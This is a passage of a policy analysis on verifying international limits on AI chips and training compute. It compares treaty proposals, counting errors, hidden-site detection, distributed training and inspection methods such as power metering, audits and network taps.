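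| Halt AI chip production | Inspectors at chip, memory and packaging plants | Few chips if every plant is open to inspectors | Weeks or months |
| Cap the chips at a declared site | Inspectors in the data hall | About 1 percent of the site's chips | One to three months |
| Build no data centers above 100 megawatts | None | About 40 megawatts at a visible site, or a whole AI hall in an existing building | Months for open construction, years for a converted building |
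| Cap AI chip production | Same as for a halt | About 66,000 H100-equivalents a quarter if Chinese plants stay closed | A year or more |
| Cap a country's total stock | Records of every chip | About 210,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 2 million | Indefinitely |

### Switching chips off or removing them

If a hall is supposed to be off, a meter can confirm that it is, and inspectors can disconnect and seal the power cables. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even if all finer monitoring fails, because the operator of a controlled facility can cut the power to every chip from one point.

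Large sites need more care because a small share of their power could run many chips. A reading of 50 kilowatts in a 10-megawatt hall is half a percent of the hall's power, enough for only about 60 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2, half a percent of the IT power is 6.2 megawatts, enough for about 7,400. Inspectors there would have to disconnect each hall separately and keep the lights and security systems running on a small separate circuit.

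The main weakness of a shutdown is that a state can reverse it. If a state expelled the inspectors, other states would know at once but have little time to respond. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, their limit for a training run, in under three hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days.

Destroying the chips would give the other parties more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose not to require this so that people could keep using existing AI models.

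Inspectors could watch the chips being shredded and then remove their serial numbers from the register. They would have to test a sample first, or the owner might shred replicas like those in the Supermicro case and keep the real chips. Supervised destruction has precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty listed the warships to be scrapped by name, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

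Harack and colleagues mention powering down or destroying chips as a theoretical option but do not pursue it, because it would badly damage a country's AI industry. A partial shutdown, such as half the halls at each site, would do less damage and be almost as easy to check, if inspectors could keep the power supplies separate.

### Halting or capping production

Under a complete halt, any AI chip made after the deadline is evidence of a violation. A cap allows some new chips, so monitors have to know how many the factories have made in total.

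Koopmanschap and Barten think that a halt to AI chip production is feasible because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines. The plants would still make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so inspectors would have to check that they weren't also making AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy because current AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI.

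The deadline matters at current production rates. If sales in 2026 reach 33 million H100-equivalents, factories will ship about 90,000 a day, and a halt that took effect one week late would add more than 600,000 to the world's stock.

Taiwan makes most of these chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

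China's own factories are the larger problem. If the parties capped Huawei's production at 132,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, its estimated shipments at the end of 2025, Huawei could make 198,000 and still appear to comply, because outside estimates can be off by a factor of 1.5. Over a year, the extra 66,000 a quarter would fill 26 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. A halt to AI chip production would be easier to check than this cap, but outsiders would still need access to the plants to tell whether a running production line was making phone processors or AI chips.

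A secret factory is less of a concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten expect one would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break the agreement. Even then, they think the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

Only two of the eight proposals compared include production caps. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the cap would allow owners to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to stop a state from building so much manufacturing capacity that it could quickly produce a dangerous stock of chips after leaving the agreement.

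The same concern explains the draft's rules on transfers. The parties would normally approve sales of chips to one another and refuse sales to anyone else. The United States and China would both have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment, because a machine can produce chips for many years while a chip is useful for only a few.

A limit on transfers is much easier to check if both governments want it to work. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, but this happened under a ban that the Chinese government did not support. The draft requires advance notice of transfers, so a missing shipment would be obvious on the day it was due, but the notice would not reveal chips that were never recorded.

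### Capping the chips at one site

A cap on the number of chips at one site would be difficult to check from outside. Satellite estimates of a site's IT power are often off by up to a factor of 1.4, and analysts also have to guess which chips the site uses. Inspectors inside the building can count the chips and identify their model.

An owner could exceed the cap by adding chips or by replacing old ones with faster ones. Suppose a site has the maximum allowed 10,000 H100s, in 313 racks. If the owner replaces the H100s in 31 of the racks with B200s, the number of chips stays the same, but the site exceeds the cap by about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Roughly 10 percent of the chips are now B200s, so a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one B200.

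If inspectors visited at random times, averaging one visit a month, they would arrive a month after the swap on average, with a 95 percent chance of arriving within three months. Resident inspectors or cameras could shorten the delay, because they could see the new servers being carried into the hall.

The parties would also need to define a site. Otherwise, an owner could divide a cluster between two neighboring buildings and run a cable between them. In the draft treaty, chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

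- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
- They are networked to work on a task together.

Inspectors can check the location and test the cables. The condition about shared tasks is harder to check because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing.

The draft also counts memory. A cluster exceeds the threshold if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. Without this rule, an owner could use slow chips to stay under a speed limit and still have enough memory to hold a large model.

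A site cap is most useful for keeping any single site so small that its owner could not do much with it before others responded. The cap does not limit a country's total computing power, and several sites can share one training run.

### Stopping the construction of large data centers

Countries could check a ban on new data centers above a certain size without access to the sites, because construction is visible by satellite. SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, is a good precedent. Each side checked the other mostly by satellite, and the agreement forbade interference with those satellites.

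Monthly images would usually reveal a large data center more than a year before it had any chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could also help, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. An order for dozens of large chillers would be worth investigating even if the buyer claimed to be building a warehouse.

Measuring a site's size is less reliable. If an estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, a site that appears to comply with a 100-megawatt limit could have 140 megawatts. To be reasonably confident that no site exceeded 100, the parties would have to question any site that appeared to exceed about 70. Even this would miss some violations, because analysts expect their estimates to be within that factor of the true value only 80 percent of the time.

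The ban would also let a state expand legally by building many 90-megawatt sites or by replacing ordinary servers in existing data centers with AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and many could house AI clusters. New cooling equipment might reveal a conversion, but the state could explain the work as maintenance or choose a design that keeps most of the equipment indoors.

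Better chips would weaken the limit even without new construction, because the same power supply could support about four times as much computing power after three years. SALT I had a similar weakness. It limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on one missile.

A construction ban therefore slows growth better than it limits computing power. It would be much stronger if combined with a halt on new chips, because a state would have no faster chips to install.

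### Capping a country's total stock

Earlier treaties often capped national totals. START I, for example, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A similar cap on AI chips would be much harder to check, since chips are far smaller than missiles and a country may have millions of them. A party would also have to count chips that its companies own or rent abroad.

#### A cap with a 5 percent counting error

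Suppose the cap is 2 million H100-equivalents and the count can be up to 5 percent too high or too low. A country with exactly 2 million complies, but its count might be 2.1 million. To avoid accusing it wrongly, the other parties would have to tolerate any count up to 2.1 million.

A country with 2.21 million could get the same count if the error went the other way. It could exceed the cap by about 210,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 21 sites of 10,000, without giving the others grounds for an accusation. In general:

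*largest stock that could escape an accusation = cap × (1 + error) ÷ (1 − error)*

If the parties think that a stock above 2 million is dangerous, they need to set the cap at about 1.81 million. That leaves a margin of 190,000, or 10.5 percent of the cap, which is slightly more than twice the counting error. They could reduce the margin to 5.3 percent by treating every count above the cap as a violation, but they would then accuse some countries that had complied. The margin would still have to exceed 5 percent because a 5 percent undercount is measured against the actual stock, which is larger than the cap.

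Counting again would help correct random errors, such as typing mistakes in an inventory, but every count would miss hidden chips. A country could therefore keep a hidden stock within the margin of error for as long as the agreement lasted.

Public estimates are much less accurate than this. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for the chips smuggled into China through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 1.12 million that it attributes to Chinese customers gives a total between 1.4 million and 2.7 million, an error of about 32 percent in either direction. By the same formula, the cap would have to be about half the level that the parties considered dangerous.

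ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also gives a highly variable estimate. It recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would help count rented chips. An agreement that gave inspectors serial numbers and factory records could allow a much better count than either estimate, but mainly for chips made after it took effect.

Even a good count of chips would be a poor way to rule out a secret project. Under a cap of 2 million chips, a count with a 5 percent error could not reveal a hidden site of 10,000, which is half a percent of the total. A cap could still keep two rivals roughly equal in overall computing power, since that requires only an approximate count.

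### What Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today

Harack and colleagues assessed five families of agreement and judged only one, pooling resources in a joint project, to be verifiable today without qualification. States often set up joint institutions, which usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. One precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, which covered industries central to its members' security and prosperity.

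Agreements to share chips or knowledge could be checked to some extent. A registry and inspections can show that chips arrived at the right data center, but the sender has to accept some risk that the recipient will resell them or use them against the sender's interests.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, or a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies. Both require evidence about particular computations, which existing equipment cannot reliably provide without exposing secrets. They rated verification as very limited for rules on AI-enabled weapons. They estimated that a crash program could make computing rules verifiable at a few important data centers in about a year.

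None of the five families is a simple cap on hardware, but Harack and colleagues say that methods for estimating aggregate compute are available and relatively mature. This supports the idea that states could agree on hardware limits before they could verify detailed rules on its use.

#### Moving chips to neutral territory

Pooling chips could also serve as a hardware limit. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could gradually move some of their computing power into data centers in a neutral country, each at the same pace. Both sides could count the chips as they arrived and monitor the data centers afterward. A state that left the agreement might lose its chips there, which would give it a reason to stay.

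Inspectors could verify with existing tools that the chips were in the building. Running sensitive work on the chips would be harder, because nobody has publicly shown how to protect such a site against the most capable intelligence services. The parties could start with work that did not need to be secret, or leave the chips switched off.

#### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also limit how the chips are connected by requiring each group of a few dozen chips to have only one slow link to the outside. Large training runs need fast communication among thousands of chips, so this limit would make them slower and more expensive. Inspectors could check the cables without learning anything about the models or data.

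The links might have to be extremely slow. Scher and Thiergart calculate, in work cited by Harack and colleagues, that making training about 100 times as difficult, after allowing for better training methods, could require a limit of around 1 megabit a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to load, so the operator would need another way to bring it in, and inspectors would have to watch that route too.

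A limit this strict would also hamper permitted work, and Harack and colleagues doubt that such blunt measures could completely prevent large training runs. An operator could easily connect a faster cable, so inspectors would need to monitor the hardware constantly instead of visiting monthly.

The parties could instead limit the number of chips in one area. But commercial data centers cluster where power and fast internet connections are available, such as Northern Virginia. Armed forces would also object to revealing the locations of their chips precisely enough to enforce the rule.

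### The rules in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 combines several of these limits. It would move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites, track new production, and require a chip to be off if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

#### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Within 120 days, each state would have to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it, and place it in a declared site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

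The draft would also keep the number of sites manageable. The international technical body that coordinates inspections could require a state to consolidate its chips further. One suggested standard is that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with regular international flights. If the world had 53 million H100-equivalents in sites of 100,000 each, there would be 530 sites, fewer than the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA already monitors.

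Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to train a model. Using fast 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training would need approval, and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. The threshold would also spare most hobbyists, since few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips.

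But outsiders would probably miss any site smaller than about 625 times this threshold, even if nobody were hiding it. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be more than 60 times the threshold and would still probably escape detection by foreign satellites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this threshold would be challenging, and they rely on each government to search its own territory while foreign inspectors monitor the search.

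That could work well against companies that ignored the rule. If the government itself were hiding chips, in practice only sites with tens of thousands of H100-equivalents would be detected, unless someone revealed a smaller one.

Smaller clusters create another gap. An organization with 625 offices could keep 16 H100s in each, for a total of 10,000, without any one office exceeding the threshold. The draft forbids owners from networking such chips into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to avoid monitoring, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing violations.

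#### Registering and tracking chips

The quarterly register and the 14-day notice for transfers would work for clusters of any size at declared sites, because inspectors would know where to look. Neither measure would reveal a site that a state had not declared.

Tracking hardware production would keep hidden sites from growing even if nobody found them, and the hardware already there would gradually wear out. Wearing out would take several years, however, and a state could do a lot of training in that time.

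The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A lower threshold would bring more chips under the law but would not make small hidden clusters easier to find.

#### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify

If the technical body decides that it cannot rule out forbidden use, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. Inspectors or approved equipment must continually confirm that they stay off. Existing tools could check this provision more reliably than any other, but only at declared sites.

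A power meter cannot rule out forbidden work at a busy site, so a shutdown could affect a large share of the world's AI chips on the first day. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips and let the agreement's technical body restrict the links between chips, their speed, or the number formats they can use. If these measures did not provide enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off until better monitoring was ready.

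Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to check. The draft allows less access for foreign inspectors there and more automated monitoring, but much of the equipment for that monitoring does not exist yet. Until it does, governments would have to admit inspectors, switch off the chips, or persuade their rivals to accept weaker evidence.

### The thresholds in four proposals

Three other proposals from 2025 set numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the figures in the table. In *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, "regulated" means that the owner needs a license, while for Scher and colleagues it means monitoring. The H100 figures are conversions based on the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

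| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Hardware prohibited above | Hardware regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
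| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

Aguirre's prohibition is the only hardware threshold that outsiders could probably enforce against a state hiding a site. The prohibition threshold proposed by Miotti and colleagues is close to the size of the smallest site that outsiders would find if nobody were hiding it. All three thresholds for regulated hardware are well below that size, so enforcing them would depend on the host government's cooperation.

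Any limit in FLOP/s also has to specify a number format, because a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow 100,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit arithmetic but only 50,000 in 8-bit.

Existing data centers exceed both limits. If the limits apply to a whole site, Colossus 2 has about 15 times the computing power that Aguirre would allow and about 150 times what Miotti and colleagues would. Its owner would have to switch off most of the chips or divide them into separate systems, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody reconnected them.

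Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit on training but no threshold for hardware. A data center with a million chips could therefore be legal, and the parties would need to find out how much computation its owner had used to train each model.

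## Could a limit on training runs be checked?

Inspectors can recount chips later, but a training run leaves behind only the model's weights, which do not show how many operations produced them. To check a FLOP limit, the parties have to watch the run as it happens or reconstruct it from records, most of which the developer writes.

Existing laws do not solve this problem. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ to report incidents and disclose how they manage risks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that European, American and British policies all rely on figures that developers report themselves and include no independent technical way to check them.

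Outsiders can try to estimate training compute instead. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI works backward from the model's benchmark scores. This assumes that the developer needed about as much compute as others did for the same performance, so an unusually efficient developer will seem to have used more than it did. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026, that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. Under a treaty, an error like that could lead a rival to wrongly accuse a company of exceeding the limit.

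### The same chips train models and run them

A large data center can finish a forbidden run quickly. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100-equivalent and 40 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours and 10²⁶ in two days. Inspectors who came once a month would see the same racks before and after the run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one run on the scale of GPT-4 would have taken less than 5 percent of the monthly capacity of the largest site of late 2025. The operator could have truthfully described the rest of the site's work as inference.

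An auditor could convert the limit into chip-hours, a unit that cloud companies already use for billing. An H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its records account for 95 percent of them, the other 5 percent is enough for a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a run of 10²⁵, the records would have to account for more than 99 percent.

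The auditor would also need to know what the chips did in those hours. During pretraining, the first stage and usually the one that requires the most communication between chips, a model learns to predict text. Thousands of chips exchange updates in a rhythm that power sensors can sometimes detect. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that generating the attempts is a large part of this work, and that it is inference. A server writing code for a training exercise is therefore doing nearly the same thing as one writing code for a customer.

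Negotiators would have to decide whether the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning count toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could technically comply while doing a great deal of reinforcement learning. Counting them would require inspectors to find out how developers used the output of what looks like ordinary inference.

Experts disagree about how much of this is possible now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and how developers divide it between training and inference, among the things states could verify today or soon. Some information about this division is already public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five leading developers, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the company's own allocation.

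In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) expects such totals to be inadequate against a covert project. Even an accurate figure for training FLOP gives little evidence of whether a developer reported its models or used them only for permitted purposes. The UN board's view seems reasonable for a company that discloses its records. A state with something to hide would be much harder to check, and Harack and colleagues had that case in mind when they judged that rules on computation were not yet verifiable.

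### How much training could a hidden site do?

At a site that nobody has declared, there are no records to audit, so the parties can only ask how much training the chips there could have done:

*training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds*

For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, this is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same site would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 10²⁷ in about nine and a half months.

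| Size of the run | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited above this in the draft by Scher and colleagues) | 3 days | 1 day | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 289 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known run) | 4 years | 16 months | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (highest proposed prohibition) | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 289 days |

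Fast 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume, would roughly halve these times.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there may well have been larger runs after Grok 4's. Companies usually keep secret how much compute they use, for competitive reasons.

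Outsiders have at best a roughly even chance of finding a state's hidden site with 10,000 H100s. Such a site could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but would need four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. If the state hid 30,000 H100s for a year, it could complete a training run of nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be difficult to break in secret, but a ban on runs above 10²⁵ would be fairly easy to break.

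But a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may be too high to prevent much. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Thirty thousand hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about three months. The state would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, which McCandlish believes are more efficient than its competitors', and additional compute for experiments. Even so, a hidden site could break a limit low enough to prohibit models like these.

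#### How long a secret run might last

Developers have a reason not to let a run drag on for years. If chips, algorithms and budgets are all improving, a run that starts later can overtake one that is already under way. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth attempting:

*longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)*

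At current growth rates, the longest training run worth doing lasts about four and a half months. Rahman then supposes that a strict agreement has slowed annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for algorithms and 3 percent for spending. The maximum rises to 740 days, because a slow run would take longer to become obsolete.

An agreement that slowed AI would therefore make long secret runs more attractive. In 740 days, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. But the state would have to keep the site secret for longer. If outsiders had a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year, they would have a 36 percent chance over the whole run.

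### Training spread over several sites

These calculations treat each site separately, but developers can train one model across several sites. They have a commercial reason to do this, since a single site may not have enough electricity for a very large run. Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, developers may compensate by using more chips, possibly in more than one cluster.

In conventional training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Rahman describes a 2025 Epoch AI study that concluded developers could link very large data centers for a single run. Its example had 23 sites, 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. In 2026, Google researchers published a method that keeps a run going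 when part of the hardware fails.

Satellites could easily see the 23 sites in Epoch's example. Small sites connected by ordinary internet links would be harder to notice. The largest published training run over such links that Rahman found used only 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than half the limit in the draft treaty. Rahman concludes, from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond such experiments, that developers could exceed low training thresholds by using scattered sites that are each too small to require registration.

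Rahman also rates possible countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory threshold for registering a cluster | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |

Training scattered across many sites is less efficient than training in a single cluster, so a cheater who scatters it needs more chips in total. A chip registry that covers most of the world's stock would make it hard to collect that many unnoticed. The main gap is chips sold before the registry existed, and no chip available today can reliably prove its location to a rival.

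A site also has to hold the model, or part of it, in memory while training it. If only sites with little memory can avoid registration, a cheater has to train a smaller model or divide it among sites, which slows the work. Rahman recommends a registration threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that a cheater would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The threshold would also raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half.

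More sites mean more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who expose financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to chip smuggling, and Rahman suggests extending it to unauthorized training runs. Investigators could also look for organizations that split large chip orders into small ones, much as banks look for customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules.

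Rahman argues that these measures together would make it possible to monitor scattered training again. The argument seems more convincing for companies than for governments, since Rahman rates none of the four as highly effective against a state. The ratings are also Rahman's judgments, and nobody has tested them against a real attempt at evasion.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Rahman cites an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining algorithms triples each year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the table shows the effect of this rate and of the slower rate of 50 percent a year that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement.

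| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency triples yearly | Time with 10,000 H100s | Compute needed at 50 percent a year | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 193 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 129 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 86 days |

A ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would stop covering this model after just over two years at the faster rate, or almost six at the slower rate. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but each tenfold cut would let a cheater break it with a tenth of the chips or in a tenth of the time.

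Some proposals would raise the thresholds in existing laws, and others would lower them. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ in California as a starting point, but since June 2026 has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish favors the lower threshold because the higher one would miss some very capable models. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

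On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that every cluster able to exploit them was supervised. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

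Vladimir Nesov replied there that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. McCandlish was describing most of the year's models, so the strongest may have taken considerably more compute. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s is still far too small, but if it takes 10²⁵, the site could train it in a month. Negotiators cannot tell how much protection a given limit would provide without knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

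#### Limiting the result instead of the compute

A limit could instead apply to what the training achieves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would account for at least some algorithmic progress.

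In Anthropic's reply to that proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create new risks.

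Loss would be no easier for rival states to verify. Companies measure it on different collections of text, so the parties would have to agree on one. Somebody would then have to run each model on that text and confirm that the developer had not substituted a weaker model.

### Checks that are available now

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how those chips are connected. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as deployable today. A provider could alert the authorities when a customer's chip-hours approached the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer could split a training run among several providers, and a company that trains models in its own data centers has no outside provider to keep the records.

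A counter inside the chip would be more direct. H100s already have counters that track the operations they perform, but these are meant for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with suitable security mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use.

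Staff interviews could help inspectors check training runs that have already finished. Inspectors could ask engineers separately which models they had worked on, when each run took place and how many chips it used, then compare the answers with the operator's logs and electricity use. Deleting a log is easier than getting dozens of people to remember the same false schedule, though a government could coach the engineers or choose which ones were interviewed.

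An audit can go deeper if the developer cooperates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one such audit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access inside Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation.

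That audit was not meant to verify a FLOP limit, but an audit under a treaty would run into the same difficulty. The Chinese government would have to accept an auditor's conclusion about an American company without seeing the evidence, and the US government would have to do the same for a Chinese company. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, who would also monitor how the company allocates its compute. This could make its figures more credible to the public, but a rival government would still want to choose its own auditors.

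If logs, interviews and audits leave too much doubt, the parties can have the chips switched off, though this also stops permitted work.

### What network monitoring would add

Engineers could add monitoring to existing data centers without redesigning the chips. In the system Cankaya proposes, devices called network taps sit on the cables and compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of the data passing through. The operator keeps the data, and the other side receives only the fingerprints. Later, inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data. If the operator has altered the data, it will no longer match the fingerprints.

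The data then goes into a sealed computing environment inside the facility, where computers supplied by each side repeat the declared work and compare the results. If the operator declared that a server was answering questions with a particular model, rerunning that model on the same inputs should reproduce the recorded answers. Inspectors learn whether the records match but do not see the model or the conversations.

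*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would provide much of the information that power meters and billing records lack. Inspectors could distinguish training from inference, identify which declared model was running, and connect each piece of work to a time and a machine. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, measures how well permitted work explains the outgoing data. The more of that data permitted work explains, the less of it could be carrying the results of undeclared work.

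Cankaya, whose system is still a working draft, wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to deploy. The system would also need guards, cameras and inspections to prevent anyone from bypassing the taps. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to solve the basic problem of how to use the traffic between chips to show that a cluster ran only the declared work. Taps can record traffic only where inspectors have installed them, so they would not detect a training run at a hidden site.

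## Would this much verification be enough for rival states?

Even with inspectors at every declared data center, a state could hide some chips. Its rivals would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could accept. American officials and senators faced the same decision over nuclear missiles, and the standard they developed does not require detecting every violation.

### The standard of adequate verification

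One standard treats verification as adequate if the other parties would discover a significant breach early enough to respond. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing on the missile treaty of that name, Milburn and Watman (1979) asked whether the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation at the start of the INF talks, gave the Senate a similar definition, which Hafemeister quotes in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Nitze said the United States should detect any militarily significant violation in time to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

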